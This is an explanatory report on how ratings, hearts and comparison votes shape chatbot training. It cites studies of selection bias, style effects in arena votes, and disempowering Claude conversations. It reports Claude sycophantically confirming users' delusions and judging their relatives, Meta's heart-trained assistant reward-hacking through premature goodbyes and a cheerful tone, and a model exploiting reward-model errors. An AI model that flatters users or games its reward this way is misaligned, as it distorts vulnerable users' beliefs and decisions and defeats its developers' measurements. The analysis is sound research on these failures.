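The developer wants to know s, but the positivity rate also depends on u/d, or how much more readily pleased users click than displeased ones. If u/d is the same for every version, the positivity rate may be far from the true level of satisfaction but will still rank the versions correctly. Raters therefore don't have to be typical for a comparison to work, as long as the new version does not change who clicks.

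That condition is harder to meet in training, which compares replies of many different kinds. For example, users rarely rate a clarifying question, however useful it was. If the developer also counts a missing reaction as 0, as Han and colleagues did with hearts, the classifier learns the product s × u. The friendly last line would then double the predicted score, from 1.4% for the plain version to 2.8% for the cheerful one.

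A developer can reduce this bias by choosing when to ask for feedback. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat app that periodically invites users to compare two replies. Users can skip the comparison only before they see the replies, so their decision cannot depend on how good those replies are, though it can still depend on what kind of people they are. Of the app's users, 89% had a college degree and the median age was 31.

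### Effort, and the choice of reactions

Netflix provides an early test of how effort affects ratings. In April 2017 it replaced its five-star scale with thumbs. Todd Yellin, then a vice president at the company, told reporters that thumbs had drawn three times as many ratings as stars in a trial. He also said viewers tended to give documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more often.

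Netflix concluded that stars were a poor guide to what people would watch. Kleinberg and colleagues model users as having an impulsive self and a considered self, which suggests another explanation: viewers may have rated films on reflection but chosen what to watch on impulse. The switch from stars to thumbs also changed the question from how good a film is to whether the viewer wants more like it. In 2022 Netflix added a double thumbs-up so that viewers could distinguish films they loved from films they liked.

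The rise in the number of ratings has been measured, but how the extra ratings affect a chatbot is conjecture. If rating is very easy, users may click on impulse, and a model could learn to provoke those clicks with a compliment or a joke. If rating takes more work, the data may mainly reflect the tastes of people who have time and technical interest. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's sample, 76% had clicked a thumb but only 29% had written a comment, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write one.

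The available reactions also matter. If users can give only a heart, training can teach a model to elicit affection, as happened at Meta when training on hearts produced more farewells. A thumbs-down button lets users object, but the developer still has to interpret the objection.

On YouTube, that interpretation can be far from what users want. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation studied 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting recommended videos. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether a click sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a removal from the viewing history, or nothing. Compared with sending nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removal from the history 29%, a dislike 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

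YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics. Even so, the volunteers had all pressed the same button for the same purpose, and the result depended on which signal YouTube received. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply can also be misread, since the user may be objecting to a false claim, a lecture or a justified refusal. A model trained on all three without distinguishing them could become more compliant when it should have become more accurate.

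Users who see no result from their feedback may also stop rating, which would add to the selection bias, but this too is conjecture. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 152 people had written comments to OpenAI. Of these, 11% had heard back, and nearly half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their concern.

### What the click judges, and when

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply might refer to one fact in it, its tone, the whole reply or the conversation up to that point. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) presents a plugin that lets users rate a whole conversation or each reply. Rating each reply gives more detailed data, and it can be easier because users do not have to reread the conversation.

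If a developer applies a conversation's thumbs-up to every reply in it, the model also gets credit for mistakes the user had to correct. If the developer applies it only to the reply above the button, a neat table may get the credit when what the user liked was advice given three turns earlier. Researchers face the same choice, and *Who's in Charge?* treats each rating in Claude as a judgement of the entire conversation.

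A user's rating of a whole conversation can differ from the opinions they voiced during it. In the 2017 Alexa Prize, a contest for chatbots on Amazon's speakers, the device asked users at the end of each conversation to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would like to speak with the bot again. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) found no correlation between these scores and the approval or disapproval that users had voiced during the conversation. Some clearly bad conversations got good scores. The scores were not necessarily wrong, because someone can enjoy a clumsy conversation, but a model trained on them would behave differently from one trained on the comments.

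Asking separate questions about accuracy and style may not do much to clarify what raters mean. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately flawed answers, in which evaluators were more lenient towards factual errors than towards answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It then replaced the overall score with a separate score for each quality. This improved language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. One likely reason is that people asked to score accuracy separately still lack the time or knowledge to check claims.

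Most interfaces ask for a rating as soon as the reply appears. *Beyond Turing* (2019) sensibly argues that this spares the user from relying on memory. But asking immediately becomes a weakness when users can't change their rating later. ChatGPT users in 2023 could not do so, even if they had learned something new, according to Cooper and Zafiroglu. A model trained on such data can learn to produce replies that make a good first impression, with no penalty if the impression fades. The trial of revisited ratings described earlier suggests that preventing changes loses real information, but it did not test the effect on a trained model.

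### Menus of reasons

After a thumbs-down, some interfaces prompt users to pick a reason from a list. BlenderBot 3 offered "nonsensical", "off topic", "inappropriate" and "other". To check these labels, Xu and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of several thousand messages and took the majority view.

| User's reaction | Messages that crowd workers called good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 90% |
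| No rating | 83% |
| Thumbs-down, other reason | 71% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 46% |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38% |

Ratings carried information, since crowd workers approved of liked messages far more often than of disliked ones. But a thumbs-up added little, because most unrated messages were good too. How often crowd workers agreed with a thumbs-down depended heavily on the user's reason for giving it. A model trained to treat every thumbs-down as proof of a bad reply would learn to avoid many messages that other people found acceptable, including more than half of those that users had called nonsensical.

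Crowd workers' judgments aren't final either, because a user may have had a good reason for a thumbs-down that a stranger couldn't see. The only menu option for such a reason was "other". No option covered a reply that was pleasant but unhelpful, or one that encouraged a bad decision. A model trained on the menu's categories could therefore improve on all of them and still have those faults.

Users may also learn from menus what kind of complaint the company wants. In 2023, ChatGPT's comment window had checkboxes based on whether a reply was helpful, honest and harmless. By 2024, a list of categories had replaced the open text box that users saw after giving a thumbs-down. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, people most often said they had written their latest comment to contribute to AI development or to comment on their particular use. Concern about social or ethical problems was the least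 common motive, apart from miscellaneous answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this partly to the interface, but they did not compare it with another design, and users may have cared most about getting their work done.

### Side-by-side choices

When users choose between two replies, they at least see an alternative. But they can notice differences in length and layout immediately, while comparing two arguments takes careful reading. A model trained on such choices could learn to write replies that look better at a glance.

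Public comparison sites provide most of the evidence. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, type a prompt, read two anonymous replies and vote. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, and in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) its operators added terms for style:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ1 × (difference in length) + γ2 × (difference in bold text) + ...

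Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning after accounting for which models wrote the replies. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, eight times that of lists, the strongest formatting feature. Adjusting for these features dropped the small model GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Scale AI saw a similar pattern in its chat app. A reply that was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other reply won 67% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer replies that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, training on their votes could reward a model for being slow.

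*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis, covers 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a comparison site backed by the French government. It found no effect of order, as the reply in position A won 49.94% of the time. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most consistent links with winning. In the fullest model, an increase of one standard deviation in a reply's bold text relative to its rival's was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn a 50% chance into 52.6%. The same increase was associated with 17% higher odds for varied vocabulary and 8% for length.

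The link with bold text was weaker when users had exchanged several messages before voting:

| One standard deviation more of ... | Higher odds of winning after one user message | After several |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 15.8% | 3.1% |
| Headers | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| Length | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Varied vocabulary | 16.2% | 13.7% |

Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the longer conversations may involve different people and different tasks. They are therefore not clear evidence that people look past the formatting as they get to know an assistant.

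Tone matters too. Arena, the organisation behind LMArena, had a language model label the tone of replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat them slightly more often than not, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. A model trained on these votes could learn to sound enthusiastic about a plan when it should calmly warn the user.

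These measured associations between style and votes don't prove that style caused the votes. A longer answer may be more complete, and a capable model may use headings because they help. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether removing the influence of style gives a better measure of ability. Removing it moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, but the adjusted ranking agreed no better with independent tests of capability than the raw ranking did. The adjustment may therefore remove some real quality along with the bias. *Style Over Substance* offers stronger evidence of causation because its researchers introduced the flaws deliberately.

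It is unclear whether these patterns carry over to thumbs ratings, since someone who rates a single reply has no shorter or plainer one to compare it with. If they do, even a slight bias in the ratings could matter. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% biased data can significantly bias a reward model towards a particular format.

### Helping users explain what is wrong

*Feedback by Design* examines why people who give colleagues useful criticism rarely do the same for a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues first interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, among them teachers, retired people and house-helpers, mostly used chatbots for simple questions. Much of the feedback they described was in messages typed during a task, which the assistant can act on at once, rather than in ratings sent to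 the developer.

The interviews revealed four barriers, and in each of them the assistant's failings and the user's reaction made each other worse:

- **Common ground.** The assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new chat, which discards everything they had established.
- **Verifiability.** The assistant makes unsupported claims, and checking them takes so long that users accept the answer after a quick look.
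- **Communication.** The assistant does not ask what an unclear complaint means, and users struggle to put the problem into words. "Explaining why is hard", as one participant roughly put it.
- **Informativeness.** The assistant does too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again", which gives it nothing to work with.

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with seven aids. Users could highlight a passage in green or red and comment on it, undo and redo steps, and compare two versions of a reply side by side. They could also open a panel in which the model asked questions to clarify a vague complaint, get advice on a message before sending it, use ready-made instructions, or ask the model to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. The interface used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers did not retrain.

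Twenty people tried both FeedbackGPT and ordinary ChatGPT in random order. They spent at least twenty minutes with each system on a writing task, such as a fellowship application or a proposal to improve their neighbourhood. These tasks drew on personal experience, so the model could not do them well without the user's help. The researchers coded every message that evaluated, corrected or guided the assistant's work, and participants scored their experience from 1 to 5.

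| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback messages specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback messages | 78% | 85% |
| Average characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the text | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Satisfaction with the conversation | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| Perceived productivity | 3.63 | 3.65 |

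The gains in relevance, detail and length were statistically significant, but the gain in clarity was not. People still wrote unclear requests such as "Need one more version". Some of the added length may be quoted text, because FeedbackGPT attached the highlighted passages to the user's message. The assistant failed about equally often in both conditions, so better answers from FeedbackGPT probably do not explain the gains.

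Participants found it easier to give feedback with the aids, but their satisfaction scores barely changed. Interviews suggest that the extra control took extra effort, and nine of the twenty participants felt that they still bore the burden of providing the right feedback. A developer who compared the two systems by satisfaction alone would have seen almost no difference, even though one produced far more usable criticism.

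The trial was small and short, covered only writing, and relied on volunteers from technology companies and universities who were willing to do an hour of demanding work. Ordinary users might ignore most of the seven aids, as they ignore the thumbs. Sharma and colleagues suggest using the highlighted passages and the replies before and after each correction as training data, so that a model could learn which sentence a user disliked and what they wanted instead. They did not train a model this way, so it is still untested whether the richer feedback would produce a better assistant.

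## What highly rated conversations contain: evidence from Claude

Researchers with access to rated conversations can check directly what users approved of. *Who's in Charge?*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, did this for Claude. Two of its four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper measured how often conversations put users' own judgement at risk, and found that users approved of those conversations more often than average.

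### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

*Who's in Charge?* treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects.

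Anthropic illustrates the three forms with a user who is going through a difficult period in a relationship and asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude confirms the suspicion without question, the user may end up with a false belief, which is reality distortion. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, it may displace the user's own values, which is value judgement distortion. If Claude drafts a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets, that is action distortion.

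Relying on others does not in itself count as disempowerment. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still act on their values. Following a doctor's advice is often sensible.

Each conversation gets a grade of none, mild, moderate or severe for each form. For beliefs, a conversation is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion. The grades for values and actions depend heavily on the user's behaviour. A conversation is moderate if the user regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person, and severe if they hand over decisions in many parts of life.

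### How common the risk is

The main sample contained 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

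| Potential for distorted ... | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The risk is concentrated in personal topics. Moderate or severe potential of some form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

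When Claude put users' beliefs at risk, the most common pattern was sycophancy, and it seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, users described being stalked by colleagues, relatives or intelligence agencies, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". The users then treated each reply as proof and added to the story. In conversations about values, Claude called users' partners and relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In conversations about actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for them to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

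Users usually asked for these replies, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back. The risk was higher among people who were in distress, were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it, or treated it as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

### What the ratings showed

The researchers used the same method to grade a separate sample of 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each month except the last. The positivity rate across the whole sample was 79.8%. For all three forms, the rate was higher among conversations flagged for moderate or severe potential, and this pattern was consistent across topics.

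The study found that flagged conversations get more approval than average. Illingworth (2026), in *The AI You Like Most Is the One Taking Over Your Decisions*, overstates this result by writing that the conversations with the highest approval were also the most likely to disempower users. For example, if 500 out of 10,000 rated conversations were flagged, and 85% of those got a thumbs-up compared with 80% overall, only 425 of the 8,000 conversations with a thumbs-up, or about 5%, would be flagged.

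Even a gap of that invented size could matter in training. In the formula used for the carpenter's letter, with λ at 0.1, a five-point lead in predicted approval multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65. This would strengthen the risky behaviour only if the replies themselves caused the extra approval, which the data cannot establish.

Users' approval also rose over time. The positivity rate fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 72.8% in December, then climbed to 83.7% in July 2025 and was the same in October. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations over the whole period, especially after May 2025, though moderate and severe cases stayed below 10%. A company that tracked only the positivity rate would have seen steady improvement from early 2025.

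The researchers could not determine why the potential rose. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time it began to rise, but the rise was gradual. Users rated more conversations on personal topics, yet the potential also grew within those topics. People may have become more willing to discuss their problems with Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

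Because both figures rose, timing may explain some of the higher approval. Flagged conversations came disproportionately from later months, when users gave a thumbs-up more often in general, but the researchers compared them with the average for the whole period. However, even if every flagged conversation came from the months with the highest approval, timing would put them only 3.9 percentage points above the baseline.

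### When users noticed the harm

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. Some users adopted a false belief and acted on it, after telling Claude things like "you've opened my eyes". Others reported that they had sent a message Claude wrote and wished they had not. In the main sample, false beliefs of this kind appeared in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. Among rated conversations, approval differed sharply between these groups:

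| What the conversation showed | Positivity rate compared with the 79.8% baseline |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, in any of the three forms | Above |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above |
| The user had made a value judgement at odds with their own values | Well below |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below |

The likely explanation is that a rating can only reflect harm the user has noticed. Someone who has become convinced that a neighbour is spying on them thinks Claude told them the truth. Most users in this group still held their beliefs at the end of the conversation, even though some had lost money or damaged relationships. Users whose message to a former partner went badly had seen what the advice led to by the time they rated the conversation, and some returned to it to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

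Part of this contrast arises because the classifier often identified misaligned actions by the user's expressed regret, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. The classifier could not detect users who acted against their values without realising it, or who realised it but never told Claude. The low ratings in this group therefore do not show that users generally rate bad advice about actions poorly.

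The result for value judgements is even weaker. While developing the classifier for harm that had already occurred, the researchers could not find any real examples involving value judgements to test it on, and the classifier detected none in the main sample. The evidence for the contrast therefore comes mainly from beliefs and actions.

### Other explanations for the higher approval

Selection bias alone could produce a gap. If users in flagged conversations were no more satisfied than others, but the satisfied ones were one and a half times as likely to click, their positivity rate would rise from 80% to 86%. The rated sample differs from ordinary use. The screening model kept about 22% of a sample of rated conversations for closer grading, compared with 7% of the main sample.

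Users may also be rating something other than the risky part of a conversation, especially since some flagged conversations ran to more than 100 exchanges. Long conversations are more likely to be rated positively because users who dislike Claude's replies tend to leave early. The ratings also don't show whether users would have liked a more careful answer just as much.

The classifier's accuracy is uncertain too. One person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 grades. The classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except severe. An error of one level can also change whether a conversation counts as flagged, because the threshold is between mild and moderate.

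Errors matter even more for the rarest cases. The classifier graded about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the screening, as severe reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that grade to 1% of harmless conversations, it could produce about that many by mistake, and a test on 50 conversations cannot rule out such an error rate. The screening model made errors in the opposite direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have flagged. The prevalence figures are best read as rough estimates.

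A more basic problem with using these grades to explain ratings is that they depend partly on how the user reacts. The grading instructions count a lack of pushback from the user as a sign of greater risk, and a conversation in which the user repeatedly questions Claude's claims gets a lower grade for reality distortion. The instructions for the screening model also list unusually strong gratitude as a warning sign. This makes sense for measuring risk, because a user who argues back is less likely to be misled. But it means the classifier partly selects for contented users, who would give more thumbs-up anyway. If Claude flattered two people equally and one objected, the objector's conversation would be less likely to be flagged and more likely to get a thumbs-down.

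For these reasons, the study is only weak evidence that users like replies because they are disempowering, but it is much better evidence that developers can't rely on ratings to detect the problem. If users had noticed the risk and disliked it, flagged conversations should have had lower ratings than others, and they did not. A developer looking for these conversations among those rated thumbs-down would have missed most of them.

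### Testing a preference model

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour risky replies. They used a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between replies. It was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

First, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a user message that could prompt a disempowering reply, such as a request to make a decision for the user. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to be as validating and directive as possible, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often drew disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 new replies to each, without those instructions, and Opus judged which of them supported disempowerment.

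The preference model chose the best reply from a growing number of candidates, up to 32. If it favoured disempowerment, disempowering replies should have made up a larger share of its choices as the number of candidates grew, but their share barely changed. For comparison, the researchers simulated one model that always chose a disempowering reply when one was available and another that always avoided them.

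Preferences can be strong in individual cases even when the average is near zero. In one conversation, a tired and hungry user with a report due asked the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply ordered the user to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The second also advised eating first, but added that the user knew their situation best and asked what sounded doable. The preference model scored the commanding reply at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply a 73% chance that a person would prefer the commanding reply.

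The commands may not have been worse for this user, who was struggling to think and had asked for a decision about lunch. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes treated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". The result may therefore be flat partly because such phrases don't affect the preference model's scores.

The experiment also did not test training on thumbs ratings. The preference model was trained on comparisons, for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a reward model fitted to Claude's thumbs ratings might behave differently. Choosing among 32 replies also optimises less strongly than a full training run. Still, the result suggests that ordinary preference training would leave this kind of behaviour roughly unchanged, because the reward provides little incentive to change it.

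### Whether people want to defer

*Who's in Charge?* also suggests that the ratings may come from a robust desire to defer. Someone who asks an assistant to write a difficult email may have decided, on reflection, that they would rather spend their effort elsewhere. Their thumbs-up would then express a considered preference, and an assistant that kept asking them to decide would serve them worse.

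Research on how people experience chatbots gives this reading some support. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in depth and found that people's use of AI depended on whether they felt it made them more capable of acting. Handing over a task can therefore feel like gaining control. But this feeling doesn't prove that people have gained control, since they may feel just as capable when acting on a false belief.

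The desire to defer also explains some forms of disempowerment better than others. People can reasonably want someone else to choose their words or plan their afternoon. It is harder to believe that a frightened user who asks "am I crazy?" wants to be told that an imaginary conspiracy is real. False beliefs were the only form of disempowerment for which approval stayed above the baseline after the harm had occurred.

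*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the study's categories with learning goals for teaching people to use AI, but it does not retest the findings on ratings. The goals correspond well to the three forms of distortion but less well to emotional attachment and dependence, and the author warns that hindsight may have influenced the matching. A replication would need rated conversations from another company's assistant. The study's grading instructions are public, so a company with such data could run the same comparison. It could also check whether the higher approval remains when the grader ignores how pleased the user seems.

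## Live trials of training on user reactions at Meta and OpenAI

The rated conversations with Claude don't show whether risky replies caused the extra approval. A company can answer such questions by training versions of an assistant differently and comparing them in an A/B test. Meta did this with heart reactions and published most of the figures. OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on thumbs ratings, released it after a successful A/B test, and withdrew it within days.

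### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts were only just common enough, since users gave them to about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. To check the link with satisfaction, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with retention, meaning whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later. They used a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several factors at once, to control for differences such as how many prompts a user had sent on the first day.

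If a proportion P of users come back, the odds of coming back are P/(1 − P). An increase of ten percentage points in the share of hearts multiplied these odds by 1.08, compared with 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 40% of new users normally came back, a ten-point increase would go with a return rate of 41.9% for hearts, 41.2% for thumbs-up, and 38.3% for thumbs-down.

### Training three versions

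The reward model learned from a million conversations, of which 100,000 ended in a reply with a heart. Hearts were a hundred times as common in this data as in real use, so the model gave the ordinary assistant's replies an average 2.2% chance of a heart, about 22 times the real figure. The overestimate does little harm in training, which depends on how replies compare with each other.

The model predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained directly on hearts. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen when it tried those versions on users.

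They then trained three versions of a larger model, which differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from users. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
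| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. Since Meta assigned users at random and changed only the weight, training on hearts almost certainly caused the increase. The size of the increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies for the lower weight and 187 to 374 for the higher one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, so they are too narrow if a few users gave many of the hearts.

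Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The version trained with the most weight on heart reactions scored 0.25 below the ordinary assistant, which implies that annotators would prefer the ordinary assistant's reply about 56% of the time. Against the version with the lower weight, they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

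Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, so users did not necessarily give hearts because replies were less helpful. The researchers attribute the loss in helpfulness to a limited optimisation budget, since training that focuses more on one reward makes less progress on the others. Safety, however, tended to fall when predicted hearts rose.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Replies did not get longer. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may come partly for a warm tone, so some of the increase there could reflect a real improvement.

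### Why the assistant learned to say goodbye

Users often give a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The end of the conversation had prompted both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model had learned only that the two occur together. When training rewarded the assistant for replies that the reward model predicted were likely to get a heart, the assistant began saying goodbye in conversations that were not ending.

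In one example, a user who had already been chatting with the assistant greeted it again. The ordinary version asked how it could help, while the higher-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version trained most heavily on hearts said goodbye in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary one.

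This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward through a shortcut that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. Hearts are especially open to it because the training data gives the same label to replies that annoy users and replies that satisfy them without getting a heart. Suppose two replies are each shown to 1,000 people. The first gets one heart and quietly satisfies the other 999 people, while the second gets two hearts and annoys the other 998. The second reply would look twice as good in Meta's data.

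The word "bye" explains little of the increase in hearts. If its link with hearts had stayed the same, the rise in replies containing it from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by about 2%, compared with the actual increase of 28%. Other kinds of farewell may have added more, but most of the gain probably came from the change of tone. Removing every unwanted goodbye would still leave an assistant trained to sound warm.

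Han and colleagues controlled the problem mainly by trying different weights. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repetitive goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, so that the assistant could say goodbye at the end of a conversation but would get no reward for doing so elsewhere.

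### Refusals and false facts

The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a reply that turns them down. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped. They left the data largely unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this effect, but it did not do so fully, and safety violations rose from 11.4% to almost 13%.

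The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones. Users did give hearts to factual answers, but someone who believes a confidently stated mistake may give it a heart too. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style.

The faults in the heart model came mostly from what moves people to give a heart, rather than from the format of the labels, which record a yes or no for a single reply instead of comparing two. Han and colleagues tested the effect of the format by taking an existing set of comparisons, keeping one reply from each pair and labelling it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting the original choices than one trained on full pairs.

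### A second team at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, describes trials of chat characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was engagement, which it measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much people used them, counting only those who used them at all). After the public launch in July 2024, the team tried eight new versions for seven days each, and seven of the eight raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

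Version 12 was the only unsuccessful version. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. It also used far too many emojis. A reward model based on users' conversations had rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful version, but one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and it now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

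After this failure, the team decided against using predicted user reactions as a direct reward. Besides the problems with clarifying questions and closing pleasantries described earlier, it found that the mix of positive and negative reactions differed greatly between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict reactions by recognising the activity without judging the reply. The model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

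The team still uses predicted thumbs-ups, but only to help rank several replies that a model writes to the same prompt. The highest-ranked replies become examples for the next version to imitate. Trained annotators' comparisons remain the main source of reward. This gives the assistant fewer chances to discover a shortcut, although a preference for flattery could still affect which examples the team selects.

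Live testing worked well for version 12 because users disliked the fault and used the product less. The other versions are harder to assess. They refused far fewer harmless requests and followed their characters' instructions better, which are real improvements. But a week of engagement figures cannot show whether someone who spends longer with an invented character is better off for it.

### Whether coming back means that a user has benefited

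Retention has some advantages over ratings because it covers the many people who never rate a reply and allows time for a reply's consequences to appear. A user who followed bad advice and regretted it may stay away. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for. The company also tracks how regularly people come back, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them.

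People return for other reasons too. The runner with the sore knee came back to ask about rehabilitation after the training plan injured her, and her return would count as a success in a retention figure. Someone whose tax problem is solved for good may have no reason to return. OpenAI notes that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

People can also return to a chatbot because they depend on it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that measures success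 by how often people return counts these users among its successes. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports experiments in which people who received sycophantic replies were more likely to say they would use the assistant again.

Meta's regression cannot separate these explanations. People who like a product on their first day are likely both to give hearts and to return, so persuading other people to give hearts might not bring them back. Even if giving hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be small, because the trial's gain in hearts was tiny compared with the ten-point step in the regression. Raising hearts from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%. If 40% of new users came back before, about five more in every 100,000 would return.

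Han and colleagues do not report whether retention changed in their trial. They suggest that premature goodbyes may please users at first but reduce engagement later. They name retention and trust as goals for future training but warn that these long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from a reply.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in the year before the episode. The next update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They involved user feedback, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent training data, and one of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

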